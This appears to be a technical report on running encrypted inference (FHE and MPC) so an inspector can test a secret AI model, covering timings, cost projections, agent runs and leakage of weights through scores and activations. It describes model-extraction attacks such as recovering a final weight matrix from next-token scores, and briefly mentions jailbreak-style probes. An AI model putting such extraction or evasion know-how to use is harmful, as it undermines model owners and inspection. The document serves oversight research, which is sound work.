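| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 366 seconds | – |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 94.5 seconds | – |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 128 | 21.6 seconds | – |
| AR-HE | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 32 | – | 26 minutes (projected, bootstrapping only) |

Generating an output token has taken from one second to 26 minutes. Within the same system, an output token takes far longer than a prompt token. In January, Park and colleagues' system processed 128 encrypted prompt tokens in 85 seconds, or 0.7 seconds each, but needed 33 seconds for each output token. Output tokens are slower because CKKS handles thousands of numbers in one operation, and a single token leaves most of that capacity unused.

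An inspector can run short-answer tests much faster than long-answer ones. A multiple-choice question needs only the prefill, because the model's answer is the letter that scores highest as the first output token. An answer of 500 tokens would take about four and a half hours at the January speed and about eight minutes at the March speed.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the generation of each output token by combining two FHE schemes, CKKS and TFHE. In CacheMir, the system it improves on, nonlinear operations take more than 70% of the time. One of these is softmax, which needs 1,024 exponentials but only one division for 1,024 scores. CKKS computes all the exponentials together but needs many repeated steps for the division. TFHE works on one number at a time but can look up any function in a table. The softmax took 44.1 seconds in CKKS, 57.9 seconds in TFHE, and 22.2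 seconds with the exponentials in CKKS and the division in TFHE. Overall, ROSETTA generates tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than CacheMir.

### Why the times differ so much

Park and colleagues' January times leave out the choice of the next token, but this step explains little of AR-HE's slowness. Kanpak and Unat tested GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, with and without the client decrypting the scores and choosing each token. Having the client do this saved the server only 2.2% of its time, and the client had to stay online for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens.

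AR-HE spends most of its time on bootstrapping, which takes 395 of the 544 seconds needed for each output token of GPT-2 small (1,072 bootstraps at 0.37 seconds each). On the same type of processor, You and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds per bootstrap, though with different encryption settings. AR-HE took 4,715 seconds per token before Kanpak and Unat stored earlier tokens' keys and values in encrypted form, skipped work that could not affect the answer, and refreshed several small results in one bootstrap.

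Software also explains much of the difference in prefill times. The Themis team first adapted an older method to Llama 3, and prefill took 1,652 seconds on one H100. Much of that time went into repeatedly converting the model's weights into the form that CKKS multiplication requires. Themis reuses the converted weights and takes 366 seconds on the same machine. You et al. used another algorithm, which took 94.5 seconds on one H100.

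Adding processors speeds up encrypted inference less than proportionally. Eight H100s shortened TurboFHE's prefill from 94.5 to 25.3 seconds, a speedup of less than four times. Some bootstraps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and the processors spend time exchanging data.

Park and colleagues' time per output token fell 33-fold between January and March, and better hardware can explain only part of that. According to figures from You and colleagues, an RTX 5090 does about 2.5 times as much integer arithmetic per second as an RTX 4090. The slides mention new algorithms but not how much each one contributed.

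The 15-second prefill has some outside support. You et al. rebuilt a later version of Park et al.'s system from its description because the code was not public. Their version took 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 processors, close to the 20 seconds Park et al. reported for that hardware. You et al. did not test generating output tokens, so the one-second figure lacks a similar check.

Several of the times are also projections. In January, Park and colleagues timed one of Llama 2's 32 layers and multiplied by 32. This shortcut is probably fairly accurate, because Themis ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 in 366 seconds, and multiplying the time for one of its middle layers by 32 gives 356 seconds. The AR-HE figure for Llama 3 is less certain, because Kanpak and Unat calculated it from a formula for the number of bootstraps and left out all other work, though the formula correctly predicted the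 number of bootstraps in every step they measured on two smaller models.

A fast encrypted model is of little use to an inspector if it answers differently from the original. The Themis team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing the nonlinear functions with polynomials raised it only from 12.67 to 12.79, but this test ran without encryption. Their paper has the placeholder "XXX" where the encrypted result should be, and the only encrypted check it reports is a single prompt, for which three runs gave the expected next token. Yu and colleagues report a 1.4% increase in perplexity for their hybrid, compared with 116% for an earlier one that used a single lookup table for each nonlinear function.

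### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

Park and colleagues can handle prompts of 4,096 tokens because they encrypt only the last 128. Their system works in three stages:

1. The owner runs the first 3,968 tokens through the model in ordinary software and stores their keys and values at every layer.
2. The owner processes the 128 encrypted tokens, comparing their queries with the stored keys and with each other's encrypted keys.
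3. The owner generates the answer one encrypted token at a time.

This works because each token in such a model depends only on earlier tokens, so if the secret part comes last, the public tokens don't depend on it.

The public tokens still add a lot of encrypted work, because any attention score between a secret token and a public one depends on the secret and has to stay encrypted. With 128 secret tokens, 3,968 public tokens and 32 separate sets of attention scores, each layer has about 16 million such scores. Bootstrapping all of them would take a very long time.

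Park and colleagues therefore designed this part of the attention step to need almost no bootstrapping. Their matrix multiplication and shortened softmax use so few levels that the owner needs to bootstrap only about 4,000 factors per layer, the ones that make each row of softmax results sum to one. Even so, attention took 1.5 of the 2.7 seconds per layer.

Extreme activations are a second obstacle, because CKKS bootstrapping is accurate only for values between −1 and 1. Park and colleagues estimate the largest value in each position from sample text. They divide each value by this bound before bootstrapping and multiply by it afterwards, which also magnifies the error. A bound of 8 removes three binary digits of precision, and a bound of 2,244, the largest value they found in the unmodified model, would remove about eleven of the twelve digits they aim for.

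They reduce these extremes by putting special tokens at the start of the prompt and rotating the model's internal vectors. For example, the list (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) has one extreme entry. Adding and subtracting the four numbers in different combinations and halving the results gives (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which lowers the largest entry from 9.7 to 5.05. The same kind of operation can restore the original list. With 4,096 entries, rotation can shrink a single extreme value up to 64-fold.

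The two techniques work best together. Using both reduced the feed-forward matrix's largest output to 1.9, compared with 12.1 for the special tokens alone and 14.9 for rotation alone. If an unusual probe produces values slightly outside the estimated range, the bootstrapping step usually loses only some precision. The polynomials that replace the nonlinear functions are more sensitive to out-of-range values, so Park and colleagues chose wider ranges for them.

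### Could an inspector accept a partly public prompt?

Park and colleagues argue that encrypting everything is impractical because useful prompts now contain long conversations, retrieved documents and reasoning steps. In their example, a user discusses tea houses in Taipei in unencrypted text and encrypts only where and when they plan to go.

An inspector could divide some probes in a similar way. The public part might contain general instructions, an answer format and a published scientific paper, and the encrypted part might contain a secret question about the paper. The 128 encrypted tokens have room for about 100 words, which is enough for most exam-style questions.

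The owner would learn something about the subject from the public part. If it is a long paper on virus culture, the owner can tell what the inspector is testing, even if the question is hidden. The inspector could put the same public text before every question, so that the owner learns the subject of the whole test but not which part each question concerns.

This method would not work for probes with a long secret part, such as questions about a classified document or attempts to bypass safety training with hundreds of harmful examples. It would also be slow for tests in which a model works on a task for many steps. Everything the model writes after reading the secret part depends on it and has to stay encrypted, so the encrypted part grows with every token.

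### MPC with 7 billion parameters and more

MPC was used on models of this size earlier. In 2023, Puma took about five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B on three servers. A year later, Rajore and colleagues tested Llama 2 with Sigma, and a 100-token question took 12.3 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the keys.

That test used a very fast connection, and two states would probably have a slower one. At one gigabit per second, sending Sigma's 12 gigabytes of online data for a 128-token pass would take about a minute and a half, and sending its 255 gigabytes of keys would take 34 minutes. FuseFSS, published in 2026, has smaller keys, but they would still take more than 25 minutes to send. BumbleBee, which needs no dealer, would need about 45 seconds per token to send 5.6 gigabytes.

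FHE prefill on eight processors now takes about as long as Sigma does over a very fast connection, and it would be much faster than Sigma over an ordinary one. But Sigma hides the weights, while most published FHE systems don't address circuit privacy, which is needed to hide them. Adding it would make an FHE inspection slower than these times.

MPC has not been run on larger models since Sigma. Das and colleagues looked for the largest model anyone had run with conventional cryptographic protection. The record rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion with Sigma in 2024, and had not risen further by July 2026. The largest models in ordinary use have more than a trillion parameters.

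### How wide is the gap, and how reliable are the comparisons?

In a review of CKKS systems, Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. At that ratio, a one-second computation would take almost three hours. They conclude that FHE remains impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer. The delay matters less for an inspector, who could leave a test running for weeks.

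In Rajore and colleagues' test, ordinary software on an H100 took 0.053 seconds for a 100-token question to Llama 2. As a rough comparison, TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds for 128 tokens of Llama 3 is about 1,800 times as long, and Themis's 366 seconds is about 7,000 times as long. For Sigma, the ratio was about 230. The gap in total work is wider, because ordinary software can process many prompts together in little more time than it needs for one.

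Such ratios compare times that different teams measured under different conditions. To examine how often this is justified, Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of their 62 systems against eight criteria. Four are what the systems keep secret, which attackers they are designed to resist, what kind of model they run and how faithfully they reproduce it. The other four are what the published figures include, whether they are averages over a batch, what network the systems used and whether the designers reported enough detail.

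Only 395 pairs ran the same kind of model. Of these, 277 also reproduced the model equally faithfully, and 58 of those also matched on secrecy, assumed attackers and which overheads they counted. Only one pair met all eight conditions, because one team had rebuilt the other's system and run both on the same test. The most common mismatch, found in 1,422 pairs, was in the assumed attackers and the number of parties. A system that relies on a dealer can be much faster than one without, but two states could use it only if they agreed on a dealer.

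Missing details rule out other comparisons. BOLT and BumbleBee are two-party systems that researchers often compare on BERT-Base. Their tests match on six of the eight conditions, but BOLT does not state whether its times are averages over a batch, and BumbleBee reports the number of message rounds only for individual components.

Das and colleagues also looked for the causes of each claimed improvement. Better cryptography contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as to the model, the hardware, the batch size or the overheads counted.

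## What would it cost to inspect a frontier model?

The largest model run under conventional MPC or FHE has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. Das and colleagues compare this with the largest ordinary models, which grew from 175 billion parameters in 2020 (GPT-3) to 540 billion in 2022 (PaLM) and about a trillion by 2025.

Researchers have run two larger models privately, but Das and colleagues leave both out of the record. The CryptoMoE system ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of the computation.

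Sigma, which relies on a dealer, set the 13-billion-parameter record. Two rival states that rejected a dealer would have to start from a lower baseline, about 7 billion parameters.

### Projections for 70 and 405 billion parameters

To estimate the cost of larger models, Das and colleagues collected 256 measurements from 20 systems. Where a system had results for several model sizes, they fitted the formula

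cost = constant × Pᵝ,

where P is the number of parameters and β shows how fast the cost grows. For Sigma's keys, β is 0.72, so a model ten times as large needs about five times as much key material. The keys grow more slowly than the model because they depend on the number of activations. Doubling the width of a layer doubles its activations but quadruples its weights.

As a check, Das and colleagues fitted the formula to Sigma's smaller models and predicted the results for the 13-billion-parameter one. The predictions were within 8% for time, 3% for data sent and 6% for keys. For systems with results for only one large model, Das and colleagues assumed that computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

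| System | Cost of one pass or output token | 7 to 13 billion (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma (two parties and a dealer) | Online time | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| | Data sent online | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| | Keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| Puma (three servers) | Time | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
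| | Data sent | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee (two parties, no dealer) | Time | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| | Data sent | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| NEXUS (FHE) | Time, 32 inputs together | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| | Time, one input | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Ordinary software generates a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so the private methods take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as long. Rival states could most easily accept BumbleBee's arrangement. With it, putting 1,000 multiple-choice questions to a model of that size would take 96 days if each question took one pass through the model.

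Das and colleagues identify a different obstacle for each method. Function secret sharing requires sending 1.4 terabytes of keys, which takes about 20 minutes over a fast local network, ten times as long as the online computation. With the two-party systems, sending the online data for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model at 100 megabits per second would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors were. FHE depends on batching, and NEXUS takes about 30 times as long per token when it handles a single input. Batching is a small obstacle for an inspector, who usually has many questions ready.

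The projections extend far beyond the data, since a model with 405 billion parameters is 31 times the size of the largest model tested. A smooth curve cannot predict sudden jumps, such as those that occur when a model outgrows the available memory or needs different encryption settings. Das and colleagues therefore trust the order of magnitude more than any specific time estimate.

The FHE projection is probably too pessimistic, because it starts from NEXUS and faster systems now exist. Park and colleagues' March time was one second per output token at 7 billion parameters. If time grows in proportion to model size, that becomes 10 seconds at 70 billion, compared with the projected 7.6 minutes. Their January time of 33 seconds would become 5.5 minutes, close to the projection.

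### A budget for a set of questions

The budget below is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. It uses Park and colleagues' March times for one eight-processor machine, which took 15 seconds to read a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens and one second for each output token.

At these speeds, 1,000 multiple-choice questions take about 4 hours. If the model instead writes 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, the writing adds 83 hours, or about 115 days at the January speeds. The 83-hour estimate depends on the figure of one second per token, which no other team has yet reproduced.

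The simplest assumption for larger models is that the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For models that use all their parameters for every token, this gives the following times on one eight-processor machine, if memory were no obstacle:

| Parameters | Reading one prompt | Each output token | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 1,000 answers of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
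| 7 billion | 15 seconds | 1 second | 4 hours | 3.6 days |
| 70 billion | 2.5 minutes | 10 seconds | 1.7 days | 36 days |
| 405 billion | 14 minutes | 58 seconds | 10 days | 7 months |
| 1 trillion | 36 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 25 days | 1.4 years |

The true growth could be slower. Kanpak and Unat calculated that their system needs 4,260 bootstraps per output token for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15,668 for one with 70 billion, which is only 3.7 times as many for a model almost nine times as large. If all the work grew at that rate, the 1,000 long answers would take about 13 days at 70 billion parameters instead of 36. But the matrix multiplications grow with the number of weights, so they would take a growing share of the time. Park and colleagues also warn that larger models produce more extreme activations, which add to the encrypted work.

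None of these times include circuit privacy, hidden scoring or protection against an owner who breaks the rules, and an inspection between rivals would need all three.

### How far more machines help

The questions in a test are independent, so an owner can divide them among many machines. With 100 machines, the 1,000 long answers from a trillion-parameter model would take about 5 days instead of 1.4 years. With 1,000 machines, each would handle one question and finish in about 12 hours. More machines would hardly shorten the test further, because a model must generate each answer one token at a time.

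Splitting one question across several processors is much less efficient than giving each processor its own question. With eight processors, You and colleagues processed a Llama 3 prompt only about four times as fast as with one, so eight processors working on separate questions would finish about twice as many in the same time. Kanpak and Unat found even less benefit when generating output tokens. Going from one processor to four shortened each step of a small model by at most 13%, because most of the work had to happen in sequence.

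The cost is modest for a state. At the cloud prices that Huang and colleagues assume, the 1,000 long answers would cost about $2,500 with a 7-billion-parameter model and $360,000 with a trillion-parameter one. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of training such a model.

MPC with a dealer could also handle a multiple-choice test. Das and colleagues project that Sigma would need 32 hours online for 1,000 questions to a 70-billion-parameter model, a little less than FHE needs in the budget above. The dealer would have to prepare 1.4 petabytes of keys, enough to fill seventy 20-terabyte hard disks.

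### Long agent runs

Many capability tests now give the model a long task instead of a question. The model acts as an agent. It writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. A test of hacking skill, for example, may let the model explore a simulated company network for hundreds of steps.

Long runs are much harder to do under encryption because each step depends on the one before. At one second per token, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 11.6 days to write a million tokens. If the time per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same run takes 116 days for a model with 70 billion parameters and four and a half years for one with a trillion. A hundred machines could carry out a hundred such runs at once but could not finish any of them sooner.

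Shorter runs are more realistic. A run of 50,000 tokens takes 14 hours with 7 billion parameters and 83 days with a trillion. Runs are also faster when the model reads more than it writes, as agents often do. Reading 128 tokens takes 15 seconds, or about 0.12 seconds each, so a million-token run at 7 billion parameters would take between two and three days if the model wrote only a tenth of the tokens. These estimates leave out the extra work that comes with a longer context.

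The owner cannot run the agent's commands, because it cannot read them. The inspector would have to decrypt each command, run it on its own computers, encrypt the output and send it back. This adds one exchange of messages per step, a negligible delay compared with the time the model takes to write a command. It also keeps the test environment secret, which may matter as much as keeping the questions secret. An inspector can leave a machine running for weeks, although a commercial customer might object to staying online that long.

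An owner that generates text under encryption cannot tell when the model has finished, so Kanpak and Unat fix the number of tokens in advance. An inspector that takes part at every step can instead decrypt each token and stop the model as soon as a command is complete. The owner then learns how long each command was, unless the inspector sometimes lets the model run past the end of a command.

The main disadvantage is that the inspector reads everything the model writes. An owner that had agreed to reveal only a final score would reveal a complete record of how its model does a difficult task, and a rival could train a model on such records. A dishonest owner could also return a damaged ciphertext and watch how the inspector reacted, which might reveal something about the decrypted text or the key. The inspector would therefore need a fixed rule for ciphertexts that decrypt to nonsense, such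 as always continuing to the agreed number of steps.

### Long contexts and memory

The budget is based on 128 encrypted tokens, but agent runs and long documents need many thousands, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues found that FHE handles longer inputs less well than MPC with binary conversion.

Generating each output token also takes longer as the text grows. Yu and colleagues measured 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a graphics processor, for models of up to 8 billion parameters and contexts of 512 to about 8,000 tokens. Kanpak and Unat project a steeper rise for their own system. Increasing the context from 32 to 2,048 tokens would make each output token of a 70-billion-parameter model take 42 times as long, from about 1.6 hours to almost three days.

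Memory may limit an inspection before running time does. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the evaluation keys take up about 53 of the processor's 64 gigabytes of memory. The remaining space is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters and 64 tokens of context. A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit at any context length, so the owner would have to divide its layers among several processors.

The encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens take up most of the space in a long run. By a rough calculation from Kanpak and Unat's layout, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 100 megabytes for each token of context, compared with about 0.13 megabytes in ordinary software. A context of 100,000 tokens would need about 10 terabytes. The inspector could shorten the context by removing old tool outputs between steps, as ordinary agent software does, but the owner would then have to reprocess the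 remaining text.

### Mixtures of experts

Many of the largest models divide each feed-forward step into separate blocks called experts. A small component, the router, selects a few experts for each token, and only those run. A model might have a trillion parameters but use only 32 billion for any one token.

In a private inspection, the router's choice of experts depends on the secret prompt, so an owner who sees which experts run learns something about the prompt. For example, if certain experts mostly handle computer code, their use suggests that the prompt is about programming. A long sequence of such choices could reveal much more.

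The owner could hide the choice by running every expert and multiplying the unwanted results by an encrypted zero. The model would then be as slow as one that uses all its parameters. Under the same proportional assumption as before, each token in the example would take about 2.4 minutes instead of 5 seconds.

CryptoMoE reduces this waste with balanced expert routing. Broadly, it gives every expert the same number of tokens, so that an expert's workload reveals nothing, and hides which expert each token goes to. This works best when the model processes many tokens at once, as when reading a prompt. When there is only one new token, there is nothing to balance. An inspector with hundreds of questions could get around this by having the model write the answers in parallel, one token of each at a time, but this isn't possible with a single agent run.

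### Faster hardware

If computation grows in proportion to parameter count, a trillion-parameter model needs about 140 times as much as a 7-billion-parameter one. New graphics processors will make up this difference only slowly. In tests by You and colleagues, the same software processed a Llama 3 prompt 1.7 times as fast on an H100 as on its predecessor, the A100. At that rate, it would take more than nine generations of processors to run a trillion-parameter model as fast as a 7-billion-parameter one runs now. Ordinary models would probably keep growing in the meantime.

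AI processors are built mainly for low-precision multiplication, whereas FHE requires exact arithmetic on large whole numbers and a lot of data movement. Researchers have therefore designed chips specifically for FHE, including F1, CraterLake, BTS and ARK. Huang and colleagues expect such chips to improve speed and cost significantly, but they knew of none on sale in 2026. Software for graphics processors has caught up with at least one of the early designs.

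Homomorphic encryption can also run on existing AI chips. *NPUFHE* (2026) presents a system that runs CKKS on Huawei's Ascend processors. This could matter for inspecting a Chinese model, because the owner would not need American chips. The chip handles the inspector's probes only in encrypted form, so the inspector does not have to trust it to keep them secret.

Huang and colleagues expect computing to keep improving faster than communication, which would gradually shift the advantage from MPC towards FHE.

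### Better algorithms and different models

Better algorithms have recently brought larger gains than better hardware, and they probably account for most of the 33-fold speedup in Park and colleagues' system. Algorithmic gains become harder to find as designers remove the obvious waste, so another hundredfold improvement is possible, but nobody can plan on it.

Developers could also build models that are easier to run under encryption. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with Mamba, a type of model that keeps a running summary of the text. For each new token, the model shrinks the old summary by some factor and adds new information, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

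Updating the summary 2,048 times would require too many consecutive multiplications for FHE. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by combining updates before applying them. Suppose one token's update is "multiply by 0.5 and add 3" and the next is "multiply by 0.8 and add 1". Together they amount to "multiply by 0.4 and add 3.4". The system can combine all neighbouring pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so doubling the length of the text adds only a few consecutive multiplications.

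With this method, a 12-layer Mamba model processed 2,048 encrypted tokens in 77 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four. The protocol hides the text and the weights from semi-honest parties, but not the architecture. Its main limitation for an inspection is that the owner must already use such a model, because an inspector would learn little about the capabilities of a deployed attention-based model by testing a different one.

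### Why scrambling the data is not enough

Some developers offer private inference with almost no overhead by rearranging or transforming the data instead of encrypting it in the usual sense. In one approach, a party receives the activations as ordinary numbers in a random order. Functions such as GELU treat every entry alike, so this party can apply them without knowing the order, which eliminates the slowest steps of MPC.

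Shuffling the activations hides less than it seems to, because their values remain visible and come from the same weights each time. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that an attacker can match up shuffled activations and then recover the weights. The recovered weights differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01. The attack worked on small models and becomes less accurate on larger ones, but an owner could not rely on that limitation against a state that might improve the attack. Das and colleagues also cite an attack on split inference, in which the user runs part of the model and sends the resulting activations to a server. The attackers reconstructed the user's input from those activations.

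*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme called equivariant encryption. The developer, Nesa, applies a secret transformation to the model once, and users send their text in a matching disguised form. Buban and colleagues report near-zero overhead and argue that there are too many possible transformations for an attacker to search.

A large number of possible keys does not make a cipher secure. Replacing each letter of the alphabet with another allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such puzzles by hand because the replacements for common letters appear just as often as the originals did. Encoding each of a language model's tokens the same way every time could leave similar patterns. CKKS avoids this by adding fresh randomness to every ciphertext, so the same word looks different each time it is encrypted.

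Equivariant encryption also does not suit an inspection, even if nobody breaks it, because whoever transforms the model sees the weights and knows the secret transformation. An owner who did this could read the inspector's probes, and an inspector who did it would have the owner's weights.

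## Can the inspector look inside the model without learning the weights?

MPC and FHE hide everything in a computation except the result that the parties agree to reveal, but they do not limit what the inspector can learn from that result. If the agreed result were the list of weights, the inspector would learn the weights even if the protocol worked perfectly. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* shows that someone who can choose each question based on earlier answers can often work out the function that produced them. In the simplest case, a linear model multiplies each input by a secret weight and adds up the products, so the input (1, 0, 0) returns the first weight, (0, 1, 0) returns the second, and so on.

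Designers of private inference systems usually exclude leaks through the model's outputs from their security claims. *Gecko* (2026), for example, treats the class probabilities that a user receives as an intended disclosure. A protocol can also decrypt more than its stated result. One search protocol in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* returns only the best few matches, but it decrypts every candidate's score to rank them.

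### How much each kind of output gives away

An inspector could ask for anything from a single verdict to a full record of the model's internal values. The table shows the most data each output could contain for a test of 1,000 questions with 300-token answers. The figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

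| Output | Size at most | What the inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail verdict | 1 bit | Whether the model reached the threshold |
| A total score out of 1,000 | 10 bits | How well the model did overall |
| Full answers | 0.64 MB | Text on which to train another model |
| Next-token scores for every output token | 60 GB | The model's width and its final weight matrix |
| Raw activations after every layer, for every output token | 79 GB | Possibly many of the other weights |

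A token carries at most about 17 bits, because 17 bits can distinguish 131,072 possibilities. The full answers therefore carry at most about 1,000 × 300 × 17 = 5.1 million bits, or 0.64 megabytes. The weights, at 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes, 25,000 times as much. The answers therefore cannot contain enough information to determine all the weights, whatever questions the inspector asks and however much computing power it has.

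The limit protects the weights less if the inspector already knows most of the model. Some developers take a public model and add a small secret change, as in the low-rank adaptation described in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025). Such a change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix may consist of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total, instead of 17 million. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 0.13 megabytes, less than the answers do.

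For next-token scores and raw activations, the limit offers no protection at all, because these outputs can be larger than the weights.

### Copying behaviour without copying weights

The limit also doesn't stop an inspector from training its own model on the answers, the kind of copying that *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) studies. The copy has different weights and possibly a different architecture, so the number of bits leaked from the original weights is a poor measure of how good the copy is.

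A state that already has a capable model only needs to teach it the skills it lacks, so even a small amount of text could help. The 300,000 tokens in the example are about as long as two or three novels, which is tiny compared with the text used to train a language model from scratch, but worked solutions to difficult problems are unusually valuable training material. If the inspector's questions are hidden, it could choose problems that its own model fails, such as problems in chip design, while the owner believes it is taking part in a weapons test.

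A few answers can also reveal secrets other than the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users can sometimes find out whose data a model was trained on, or extract passages of that data word for word.

### What next-token scores reveal

Bucknall and colleagues point out that next-token scores reduce inspectors' need to run each question many times, and that some standard measures of accuracy require them.

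The scores also expose part of the model. As the first section explained, enough lists of scores reveal the length of the vectors they come from. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the same lists also reveal the matrix that turns those vectors into scores. For less than $20, they extracted this complete matrix from each of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They found the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and OpenAI confirmed it.

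OpenAI's interface showed users the scores of only the top five tokens, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By doing this repeatedly, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full lists of scores. With more queries, they could do so when the interface showed no scores, by observing which token scored highest.

The researchers recovered the final matrix multiplied by another, unknown matrix, so they did not learn the individual weights exactly. They saw no obvious way to continue to earlier layers because of the nonlinear functions in between. In the example with 8 billion parameters, the final matrix contains about 5% of the weights.

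OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and OpenAI has since become more restrictive. Its reasoning models have not returned log probabilities since o1-preview, according to users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on its developer forum. A later thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that both models still returned them with reasoning switched off.

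Even a few scores can reveal something about how a company runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 scores from a single request to identify the number format a model used for those scores. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

An inspection can keep most of the benefit of these scores without releasing them. For example, the Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The protocol can compute this error for every question and release only the average. An owner that must release full lists of scores can at least disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2's vectors appear to have 1,024 entries instead of 768 by adding columns to the final matrix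 and feeding them random noise.

### A hidden probe on the activations

A model's activations can reveal information that its answers do not. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers to detect harmful content from the last-layer activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The classifiers achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks.

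The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. It uses a direction, which is a list with one number for each entry of the activation vector. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total suggests that the property is present. For example, if the activation vector is (2, −1, 3, 0.5) and the inspector's secret direction is (0.5, 1, 1, −2), the products are 1, −1, 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

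Under FHE, the owner's machine already holds the activations as a ciphertext that only the inspector can decrypt. The inspector encrypts its direction under the same key and sends it to the owner. The owner multiplies the two ciphertexts and adds up the slots by rotating the list:

| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Products rotated by two slots | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
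| Sum | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Sum rotated by one slot | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Final sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each doubling of the vector's length adds one rotation, so a vector of 4,096 entries takes 12. Garimella and colleagues needed 272 rotations for a single feed-forward matrix of Llama 3, and the model has 32 layers with several matrices each. The probe therefore adds almost no running time. In MPC, the probe takes 4,096 multiplications in one round of messages, while running the model on one token takes about 8 billion.

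The owner has to zero the ciphertext's other slots before returning it, because they may contain partial sums from other tokens. The owner also has to add circuit privacy so that the ciphertext reveals only the total.

### How many readings are too many?

Each reading gives the inspector one equation about the activation vector. If the vector has two entries, and a reading along the direction (1, 1) gives 5 while one along (1, −1) gives 1, the entries must be 3 and 2. Likewise, 4,096 independent readings at the same layer and token reveal a vector of 4,096 entries.

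A single precise reading can reveal several activations, so limiting the number of readings is not enough. For example, if three entries are 3, 7 and 2, a reading along the direction (1, 1000, 1000000) gives 2,007,003, which shows all three. The owner should therefore also limit the number of digits in each reading, or release only whether the total exceeds a threshold. An inspector who can repeat the reading with different thresholds can still narrow down the total, to about one part in a thousand of its possible range after ten yes-or-no answers.

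Activations put the weights at greater risk when the inspector can see both the inputs and outputs of a matrix. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) notes that an attacker who can choose the inputs recovers the matrix as easily as the linear model above. An inspector chooses only the prompt, but each token still provides one pair of input and output vectors. With 4,096 independent pairs, the inspector can use ordinary linear algebra to recover all 17 million weights of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so a few thousand tokens of text could be enough.

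Frery and colleagues' system protects the client's input but not the model. The server multiplies encrypted activations by the weights of Llama 3.2, and the client decrypts the result of every multiplication. This is harmless only because those weights are public.

Linear probes are much safer than raw activations if the owner caps their number. The inspector would need about 34 million readings to collect 4,096 pairs of vectors one reading at a time. Ten thousand 16-bit readings would total 20 kilobytes, while a single such matrix takes up 34 megabytes. Gradients, which show how the output would change if a value in the model changed, need tighter limits. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who could see gradients made a nearly exact copy of a two-layer network.

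### What researchers have built

No published system appears to apply an inspector's secret probe to the activations of a secret language model under MPC or FHE, though researchers have built the main parts separately.

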